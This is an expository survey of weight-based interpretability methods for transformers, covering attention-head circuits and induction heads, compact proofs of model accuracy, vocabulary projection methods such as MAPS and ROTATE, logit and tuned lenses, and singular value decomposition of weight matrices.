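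The tables can also explain a model's mistakes. Since a head stores where it attends separately from what it writes, it can't represent every combination of three tokens. If one head makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after "keep", its QK table must link "keep" to both "in" and "at", and its OV table must link "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables, but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

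With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people can only look at the largest. A small entry doesn't show that the model ignores a relation, because another head may already handle it. Entries in the QK table are also hard to compare between different current tokens, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores for the same current token. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

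### Measuring copying with eigenvalues

Many of the large entries in these tables are for copying, where a token raises its own logit. We can detect this from the eigenvalues of the OV table. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, so a positive eigenvalue means that the combination raises its own logits. A convenient copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}.$$

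It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, and close to 0 for a random matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues tend to balance. The changes of basis in the previous section don't affect it, provided we first remove any constant shared by all the logits. It also takes little compute, because the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. We can therefore use a matrix with 64 rows, the width of the head, instead of one with 50,000.

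In one of the one-layer models, the eigenvalues indicated that 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables. But a high score doesn't guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

where each column belongs to an attended token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1. Yet the second column shows that attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues do imply copying on average. Elhage and colleagues treat them as strong evidence rather than proof. They also point out that heads in slightly larger models copy properties such as gender or tense instead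 of particular tokens, which makes it harder to say what should count as copying.

### How two heads form an induction head

In a model with two layers, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. It can do so through its queries, keys or values, and these three kinds of connection are called Q-, K- and V-composition. We can measure each from the weights. If primes mark the first-layer head, the score for K-composition is

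$$\frac{\|W_Q^TW_K\,W_O'W_V'\|_F}{\|W_Q^TW_K\|_F\;\|W_O'W_V'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition we use the transpose $W_K^TW_Q$ in place of $W_Q^TW_K$, and for V-composition we use the second head's OV product. Random matrices also have some overlap, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for matrices of the same shapes. The scores stay the same under rotations of the stream, but not under every invertible change of basis.

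In the two-layer model they analyzed, the clearest connection was K-composition between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence in the way it continued earlier in the text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text, treat each word as one token, and let the model reach "Harry" a second time:

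1. At the position of "Potter", the first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about "Harry" into the stream.
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Potter", because that key contains the information that "Harry" came before.
3. The induction head attends to "Potter" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Potter" as the next token.

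A copying head in a one-layer model can rely only on general statistics about which tokens tend to follow each other. An induction head uses what came earlier in the same text, so it works even on sequences that never occurred in training.

This account predicts that two products have mostly positive eigenvalues. One is the induction head's OV table, because the head has to copy. The other is

$$W_E^TW_Q^TW_K\,W_O'W_V'W_E,$$

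which compares the current token with the token before the attended one, and has to give a high score when they are the same. All the induction heads in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. One might worry that this is circular, since the researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition. But a large norm implies nothing about the signs of the eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the account predicts. The case for induction heads therefore rests on both the weights and the model's behaviour.

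The first published diagram of the composition scores contained an error. To save computation, the researchers' software swapped the order of matrices in a product, which preserves the eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $AB$ and $BA$ have only zero eigenvalues, but $AB$ has norm 1 and $BA$ has norm 0. The corrected diagram still shows the connection to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is thus the simplest form of induction, and this model uses a more complicated one.

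### Where exact products stop working

Attention patterns still depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues run the model once on a text, record the attention patterns and hold them fixed. This makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, but only for that text. The problem grows in deeper models because attention scores in later layers depend on attention patterns in earlier ones. This limit comes from the architecture, so better mathematics won't remove it.

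MLP layers are a more serious obstacle because they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In a one-layer model, we can still multiply the matrices before the nonlinearity and those after it. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the input and output weights of the MLP, then $W_1W_E$ shows how each token affects each neuron directly, $W_1W_OW_VW_E$ shows the effect of a token that a head attends to, and $W_UW_2$ shows how each neuron changes the logits. But we can't multiply through the nonlinearity, and stopping at a neuron helps only if we know what the neuron represents. Olah writes in an update to the work of Elhage and colleagues that, by February 2023, other researchers had found strong evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Transcoders have since eased this problem by replacing neurons with learned features, but they must be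 trained on activations.

Normalization is easier to handle. We can fold all of it into the neighbouring matrices except a scale factor that depends on the input. This factor changes a path's strength but not which tokens the path connects. Elhage and colleagues suggest training models with batch normalization instead, which has a fixed scale after training, so it can be folded in completely.

Finally, a deep model has too many paths. With fixed attention patterns, a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(1+H)^L$ paths from a token to the logits, because a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths, of which 144 go through two heads. A model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, would have about $10^{107}$ paths even with only 12 heads per layer.

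Elhage and colleagues measure how much paths of each length contribute by running the model repeatedly with the attention patterns fixed. On the first run, they save the output of every head but add zeros to the residual stream instead, so only the direct path reaches the logits. On each later run, they add the outputs saved on the previous run, which adds paths through one more head. The change in loss between runs measures the contribution of the added paths. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads made little difference, which justified ignoring 144 of the 169 paths. That result depends on the text used for the test, and longer paths may matter more in larger models. The method also treats each head as a unit, which works less well if several heads share one computation.

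### Proofs about a small transformer

These obstacles matter less in a very small model, where exact products can support a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream and no MLP or normalization. They trained 151 such models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. To check that their proofs carried over, they trained another 604 models on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, in one case with a larger vocabulary.

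The models solve the task by attending to the largest number and copying it. The QK table, which has a row for each possible final number and a column for each number it might attend to, is close to rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. The row direction is almost constant, so the final number barely affects where the head attends. The column direction rises steadily with the size of the attended number. Increasing that number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its share of attention by about $e^{1.24}\approx3.4$. In the OV table, all but the six or seven smallest numbers raise their own logit more than any other. The direct path and the position-dependent parts of the tables have little effect.

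Gross and colleagues used this description to derive proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some number $b$. Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, $b$ is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of a proof depends mostly on how much computation the program needs.

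A brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, or about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A second proof uses the separation into QK, OV and direct paths to reduce the number of cases. It considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. The model answers correctly on an input if it does so on every such sequence made from the input's numbers with the same largest and final numbers. Roughly speaking, the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model closer to a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

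Even shorter proofs check pairs of numbers instead of every combination of three, and assume the worst about whatever is left. For example, the attention scores rise with the size of the number, so a proof can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume each does as much damage as the worst in the group.

Assuming the worst separately for different parts of the model can make a bound much looser than necessary. Suppose we want a lower bound on $y + (-y+z)$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is $-0.1$ or $0.1$. The true minimum is $-0.1$. If we minimize the two parts separately, we get $0 + (-10.1) = -10.1$, because the first part uses $y=0$ and the second uses $y=10$. We can avoid this by moving the average of the second part over $z$, which is $-y$, into the first. The first part is then always 0 and the remainder is at least $-0.1$, so the bound is exact. Gross and colleagues applied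 this trick and others at different points in the calculation, producing 100 variants of the shorter proof and 102 proof strategies in all. The table shows average results for some of them on the 151 main models.

| Proof | Floating-point operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
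| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic with a low-rank QK table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same with a cheaper bound on the QK error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column estimates how many numbers a proof has to look up because it has no simpler description of them. Proofs that use more understanding have fewer numbers to look up and need less computation, but they usually prove a lower accuracy. The cubic proof is a very good tradeoff, since it uses about four million times less computation than brute force and proves an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs use about 16 times less computation than the cubic proof but prove much lower accuracies, and at this size they differ little from each other in computation.

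More understanding leads to weaker bounds because a proof that relies on a simple description must allow for possible errors wherever the model departs from it. The bound therefore shows how well the description fits the model. Among proofs of the same kind that treat the QK table as rank-one, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose tables were closer to rank-one. Gross and colleagues therefore propose using the length and tightness of proofs to grade interpretations. In the most direct version of this comparison, closeness to rank-one explained about 41% of the variation in the bounds, so other factors matter too.

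The advantage over brute force grows quickly with longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Because the proof covers every possible sequence, it gives a guarantee that testing a sample of inputs cannot. The proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding for future work.

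### Why errors without structure defeat short proofs

The QK table is a product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. The product is very close to rank-one, but proving this takes a fair amount of work. Gross and colleagues tried to save this work by approximating each matrix separately with a rank-one matrix. Each approximation leaves an error, and a proof that doesn't track how the errors combine must allow for the worst case. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee about accuracy.

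A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of four errors is a rank-one matrix of size 1 in 32 dimensions. The size of their product is the product of three dot products, one for each pair of adjacent matrices. If all the directions line up, each dot product is 1, so the result is also 1. If the directions are random, each dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{32}\approx0.18$, and the result is about 0.006. A proof can't assume the directions are random, and checking how they line up takes the computation the shorter proof was supposed to save.

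The gap would widen with every further matrix, a serious concern for deep networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors stay small as they pass through a network. If so, better interpretation would not help, because there would be nothing more to understand. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates would probably work for larger models, but would give up the guarantee against unusual inputs.

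The researchers also failed to find a short description of the OV table, even though all it does is copy, and had to multiply it out in full. They acknowledge that the proofs didn't give them qualitatively new insights about the model.

### Extending the proofs to an MLP

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP in models that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, so that 50 plus 20 gives 11. Each model has one layer with 512 ReLU neurons, and its attention is fixed at one half for every token, so it doesn't depend on the input. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs in such models, but they had established this by trying every input.

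Since everything before and after the ReLU is linear, Yip and colleagues could multiply together the matrices on each side. One product gives each neuron's response to every input number, and the other gives its effect on every possible answer $c$. Both are close to cosine waves. For most neurons, a single frequency $k$ accounts for over 96% of the variation in the input weights and over 98% in the output weights. The phase of the output wave is almost exactly twice the phase $\phi$ of the input wave.

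This pattern makes sense if the MLP is approximating an integral. Averaging the waves for $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\tfrac12\big[\cos(ka+\phi)+\cos(kb+\phi)\big] = \cos\!\big(\tfrac k2(a-b)\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\big).$$

The first factor is the same for every neuron with frequency $k$, so we can set it aside for now. Each neuron applies the ReLU to the second factor and multiplies the result by its output wave. If the phases of the neurons cover the circle evenly, adding up their contributions approximates

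$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, and its weights determine the width. A model uses several frequencies, usually three to five, and adds the results.

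This description lets us bound the MLP's error without trying every input. The key part of the function under the integral changes by at most 2 for each unit of $\phi$, so we can bound the error from one rectangle using only how far it extends from the neuron's phase. Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons, and the total holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. Yip and colleagues proved that the relative error was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the description captures some of what the MLP does, but it applies to the approximation of the integral and doesn't guarantee that the model adds correctly. The bound is loose for much the same reason as before. Errors from gaps between neurons in one part of the circle partly cancel errors from crowding in another, and the researchers had no efficient way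 to account for this.

Of 151 models trained to see whether the pattern was typical, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for every neuron. Among the frequencies used by these 100 models, 82% had true errors below 0.1, with a median proven bound of 0.40. The description therefore fits most of the models, but a sizeable minority depart from it.

Analyzing the weights in this detail also solved a puzzle about the factor $\cos(\tfrac k2(a-b))$. When this factor is close to zero, the signal for the correct answer should nearly vanish. Yet a formula without the factor explained 98% of the variation in the logits, compared with 86% for a formula that included its absolute value. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave favours the correct answer precisely when the main signal is weak. The earlier account of the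 algorithm did not include it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to evaluate explanations of a network, and cites further work on these proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). In this framework, someone supplies an explanation, which has to come from another method, and a program uses it with the weights to calculate a guaranteed level of performance.

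## Translating weights into vocabulary tokens

Multiplying matrices along every path through a deep model is impractical. Vocabulary projection is a shortcut that multiplies a single weight vector from anywhere in the network by the embedding or unembedding matrix, as if there were no layers in between, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

When an MLP neuron with output weights $v$ fires, it adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream, so $W_Uv$ shows how the neuron would change each token's logit if later layers did not alter its contribution. For example, in a model with a two-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, the rows of $W_U$ might be $(1,0)$ for "cat", $(0,1)$ for "dog" and $(-1,-1)$ for "the". If $v=(1,2)$, the entries of $W_Uv$ are 1, 2 and $-3$, so the neuron promotes "dog" most and suppresses "the". For a vector $w$ that reads from the stream, $W_E^Tw$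 shows how strongly each token's embedding would activate it.

Both calculations give the same result after any invertible change of basis in the residual stream. However, researchers often apply $W_U$ to read vectors too, and $W_Uw$ stays the same only under rotations and reflections. The projection also works for singular vectors and the output vectors of transcoder features.

### Projecting every part of a transformer

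In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended vocabulary projection to all the main weight matrices of a transformer. They worked mostly with GPT-2, which uses one matrix $E$ for both embedding and unembedding. Their method produces two token lists for each MLP neuron, one from its input weights and one from its output weights. For each attention head, it produces two tables of token pairs, one from the QK product and one from the OV product.

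Their justification starts from an identity. If $E'$ is a matrix for which $EE'$ is the identity, then for a stream vector $h$ and a neuron's input weights $k$,

$$h^Tk = (h^TE)(E'k).$$

The neuron's response is thus a comparison between two lists of token scores. The standard choice for $E'$ is the pseudo-inverse, but people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top tokens it produced represented the vector poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore used $E^T$. The identity no longer holds exactly with $E^T$, so the lists show how similar a weight vector is to each token's embedding rather than restating the network's calculation.

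"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" found heads in GPT-2 medium whose top token pairs concerned gender, geography or parts of words, though the researchers picked these heads by hand. They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and projected the stream vectors and the most active weight vectors in each layer onto the vocabulary. The active weight vectors shared more top tokens with the stream vectors from the same layer and input than with a randomly chosen stream vector. After fine-tuning a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the researchers projected the changes in its weights and often found words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for the matrices that read from the stream but not for those that write to it, possibly because the fine-tuned model wrote to a new classification layer instead of the unembedding.

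Projection also lets us compare different models. Two models trained from different random seeds have no common basis for their residual streams, but they can share a vocabulary. Dar and colleagues projected the weights of pairs of BERT models and matched the layers whose token scores correlated best. Layers tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model, whereas the matches looked random without projection.

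A harder test was to pass stream vectors from GPT-2 medium through the vocabulary and into the last three layers of the fine-tuned classifier. Accuracy reached about 70% for three of 11 random seeds and was not clearly above the 50% expected by chance for the other eight. Vocabulary scores therefore seem good enough to match layers but rarely preserve enough detail for one model to continue another's calculation.

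### Finding what attention heads do

A head's OV table, $W_UW_OW_VW_E$, has billions of entries. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, search it with lists of known token pairs. To look for heads that map countries to capitals, their method, MAPS, uses pairs such as France and Paris. For each country, it checks whether the capital is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most. The head's relation score is the fraction of pairs that pass:

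$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\big[t\in\text{top}_k(m_s)\big].$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $m_s$ contains the table's scores for the attended token $s$. If a head ranks the capital in the top $k$ for 30 of 40 countries, it scores 0.75. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. Flipping the signs in the table finds heads that suppress the second token.

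Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 0.15. Since this is a low bar, they also scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. None passed in the other five models, so similarities between token embeddings can't explain most of the results.

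They first passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer, except for Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without this step. The step requires no text, but the resulting table is no longer a pure matrix product.

To check the scores, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's actual output into the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1 8B, when the head attended only to the word in question, these projections correlated with the weight-based scores at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations, but at just 0.44 for matching jobs to workplaces. For matching words to their last letters, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head attended normally. Both the scores and the projections use the unembedding, so comparing them can't show whether the promoted tokens affect the model's answer.

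An ablation test, which removes a component and measures what changes, can show this. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads (up to 150 in most models) to zero and asked questions that required the relation. Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, but stayed at 95% when they removed randomly chosen heads instead. Removing the heads for capitals didn't reduce accuracy on tasks for other relations. The effect was less specific for comparatives such as "bigger", where accuracy fell from 91% to 20% but also fell on other tasks, from 92% to 63%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models.

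A readable table shows only what a head would write directly. Ablating the head shows whether the rest of the network depends on it, but this requires running the model on inputs, even when the method under test doesn't. The ablation evidence therefore covers only the relations and prompts the researchers chose.

MAPS can also describe a head without a list of relations. The largest entries in the table tend to belong to tokens with long embedding vectors, so Elhelo and Geva instead select the tokens whose embeddings the OV product lengthens most, relative to their original length. They then list the tokens that the head promotes for each selected token and ask GPT-4o, a language model, to describe any pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o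 about whether there was a pattern.

### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

The token list of an MLP neuron often mixes several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a data-free method called ROTATE to separate them. It relies on kurtosis, the same measure of heavy tails that showed some stream coordinates to be special, but with 3 subtracted so that a normal distribution scores zero:

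$$\text{Kurt}(z)=\text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3.$$

Here $z$ contains the neuron's score for every token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores.

Consider a vocabulary of ten tokens and a vector that gives one token a score of 10 and the others 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standardized scores are 3 for the chosen token and $-\tfrac13$ for the rest. The kurtosis is

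$$\frac{3^4+9\cdot(1/3)^4}{10}-3\approx5.11.$$

If the vector instead gives 10 to each of two unrelated tokens, the kurtosis is only 0.25. Splitting it into two parts, one for each token, would give each part a kurtosis of 5.11. ROTATE looks for such high-kurtosis parts.

To show that kurtosis is a useful measure, Avrahamy and colleagues examined "concept vectors", neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts in two 7-billion-parameter models. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other. This evidence is partly circular because the concept vectors were already known for their coherent token lists, but removing them had also damaged the models' knowledge of those concepts. In another model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, so high kurtosis reflects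 something the model learned.

ROTATE splits a weight vector $w$ as follows:

1. It applies a reflection $R = I-2hh^T/\|h\|^2$, where $h$ starts out random, to get a new vector $v=Rw$.
2. It adjusts $h$ by gradient descent to minimize
$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(W_Uv)\big)+1-\cos(w,v).$$
The first term favours high kurtosis and the rest keeps $v$ close to $w$.
3. It saves $v$ as a "vocabulary channel", masks the tokens with extreme scores so that they no longer count, and starts again.

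A reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so the method searches over all directions. This explains why combining two reflections, which makes a true rotation, worked no better. The masking is essential because without it nearly every run found the same channel. With 50 channels per weight vector, the reconstructed vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. Processing a layer takes several hours on one high-end GPU, even though the method uses no data.

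The channels help explain one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, which fires positively on technical text about negative and positive values, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". In this model's gated MLPs, $W_{\text{gate}}$ controls whether a neuron fires and $W_{\text{up}}$ determines the sign. This neuron's gate has separate channels for "negative" and "until", and its output weights have channels for "positive", "wasn't" and "waiting", among others. When the neuron fires negatively, the sign of its output flips, so it promotes the words about delay that it would otherwise suppress.

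### Do the channels describe the neuron?

Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE's vocabulary channels reveal tokens that direct projection of the neuron misses. For 20 neurons in Gemma, they looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's original list from direct projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about where a random token would fall.

The channels could be artefacts of the search. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 to $w$ can still have a cosine of about 0.44 to almost any token we choose. Keeping $v$ close to $w$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the channel's tokens are related to the neuron. Searches from different random starts find similar channels, but this might reflect the unembedding matrix more than the neuron. The best evidence on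 whether the channels are real comes from running the model.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel counted as faithful if the sentences that fit activated the neuron significantly more strongly than those that didn't. To measure completeness, the researchers took texts that strongly activate a neuron and asked a language model to pick the best explanation from five descriptions. One described the neuron's best-matching channel, and the other four described channels of other neurons. The table compares ROTATE with the better of two baselines that use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

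| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE clearly outperformed random baselines, which scored 0.17 to 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness, although roughly half the Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. The language model that wrote the descriptions also saw text that activated the channel, drawn from a collection of 2 million tokens, so the descriptions were not data-free. But this text can't explain the result by itself. A simpler method that splits the neuron's original token list into successive groups of 50 also used this text and scored only 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness.

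The ablation tests remove a channel $v$, scaled to length 1, from the weights $w$, leaving $w-(w\cdot v)v$. On the input side, Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating examples to the channel it matched best. Removing that channel pushed the activation towards zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. The sorting favours a large drop because it picks examples that align with the removed channel. The small effect of removing a different channel is more informative, because it would be unlikely if the channels overlapped heavily.

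To test the output side, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt in place of a token's embedding and let the model continue the text. Removing a channel made its top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the continuations. Removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average. The standard deviations were 55 to 60 percentage points, however, so individual channels often affected one another. The test also inserts the vector at the start of the network, not at the layer where the neuron adds its output. It shows that the model can recover the concepts from the vector, but not that the neuron promotes them in ordinary text.

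Finally, they combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons in Llama, and a language model judged whether these or activation-based descriptions better explained a given activation. ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a strong activation-based method on moderately strong activations. It nearly tied on the strongest activations with a baseline that combines activating text with ordinary vocabulary projection. Combining channels can obscure the main concept. For a neuron that responded to "poem", the judge preferred a short description about poetic forms to ROTATE's long one, which began with code snippets.

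### When inner layers use different coordinates

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction means the same thing inside the network as it does at the input or output. The residual stream partly supports this, since a vector written in one layer stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it. But a later layer can read that vector and write something different, so inner layers can use directions that don't correspond to tokens.

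Most evidence on this comes from activations. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, treating the remaining layers as if they did nothing (*U-Space*, 2026). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the current token instead of a plausible next one. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation in the stream also changed steadily from layer to layer.

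The tuned lens learns a correction $A_\ell h+b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ and applies it before the unembedding. Its predictions come much closer to the model's final output than those made without the correction. For a neuron's weight vector, only $A_\ell$ would matter, because $b_\ell$ is added whether or not the neuron fires.

Early layers are usually the hardest to read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that rare tokens dominate the logit lens's top predictions there, probably because most of the vocabulary consists of rare tokens and the lens can't decode those layers. With MAPS, Elhelo and Geva found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in middle and upper layers but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. ROTATE beat chance in layer 2 of Gemma, the earliest layer tested, so early layers are at least partly readable.

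The learned gains in the final normalization can also change a token list. If the gains in the three-token example are 3 and 1, the score for "cat" rises from 1 to 3 while "dog" stays at 2, so the top token changes. The division in normalization changes only a vector's length, but unequal gains can also change its direction. Dar and colleagues ignored normalization on the grounds that it affects only length, and they report that their projections worked well in practice. Folding the gains into the weights before projecting fixes the problem without any data.

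Tokens with very long rows in $W_U$ cause a different kind of error. A token's score is proportional to the length of its row, so such a token can appear near the top of many unrelated lists. ROTATE is especially prone to this error because it searches for extreme scores. It often converged on "glitch tokens", whose embeddings received little training and have extreme lengths, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude known glitch tokens in advance.

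Some things a network represents have no corresponding token, such as a word's position in the text, an idiom, or how confident the model should be. Projecting the vectors for these things onto the vocabulary still produces a list of tokens, and a reader may see a meaningless pattern in it.

A newer correction, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. It also reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps of a calculation and show the final answer. To score tokens for a direction $v$ with the Jacobian lens, we calculate $W_UJ_\ell v$, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does for directions found in activations. According to *U-Space*,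 the lens works best after the first third of the network and before the final layers. Calculating $J_\ell$ requires running the model on text, so a projection that uses it is not data-free.

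## Singular value decomposition of weight matrices

ROTATE has to search for the parts of a single neuron's weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits up a whole matrix with a standard calculation that needs no search and no data. It writes a matrix $W$ as

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^T+\sigma_2u_2v_2^T+\dots+\sigma_ru_rv_r^T.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads the direction $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$. All these vectors have length 1. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive and run from largest to smallest, and the number of terms $r$ is the rank of the matrix. For example,

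$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The larger part has a singular value of about 6.7, reads the direction $(1,1)$ and writes $(1,3)$. The smaller part has a singular value of about 2.2, reads $(1,-1)$ and writes $(3,-1)$.

Among inputs of length 1, $v_1$ gives the longest output when multiplied by $W$, and $v_2$ gives the longest output among those perpendicular to $v_1$. Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the closest rank-$k$ approximation to $W$. If the singular values all differ, the terms are unique, so SVD is an obvious choice among the infinitely many ways to write $W$ as a sum of rank-one matrices. But the calculation doesn't take into account what the network represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, observe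 that several studies had assumed without sound justification that singular vectors reveal features.

### Singular vectors as token lists

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture applied SVD to GPT-2 models, mainly GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. They decomposed the OV product of each head and the input and output matrices of each MLP. They then used vocabulary projection to get a token list for each singular vector.

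Many of the lists had a clear theme. The singular vectors of one head in layer 22 covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, which seemed to be parts of one broad subject. MLP matrices mixed more subjects, though most individual vectors had one theme. Since $(-u)(-v)^T=uv^T$, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and each vector has a second list of tokens at its negative end. Sometimes the two ends were opposites, such as fire and ice.

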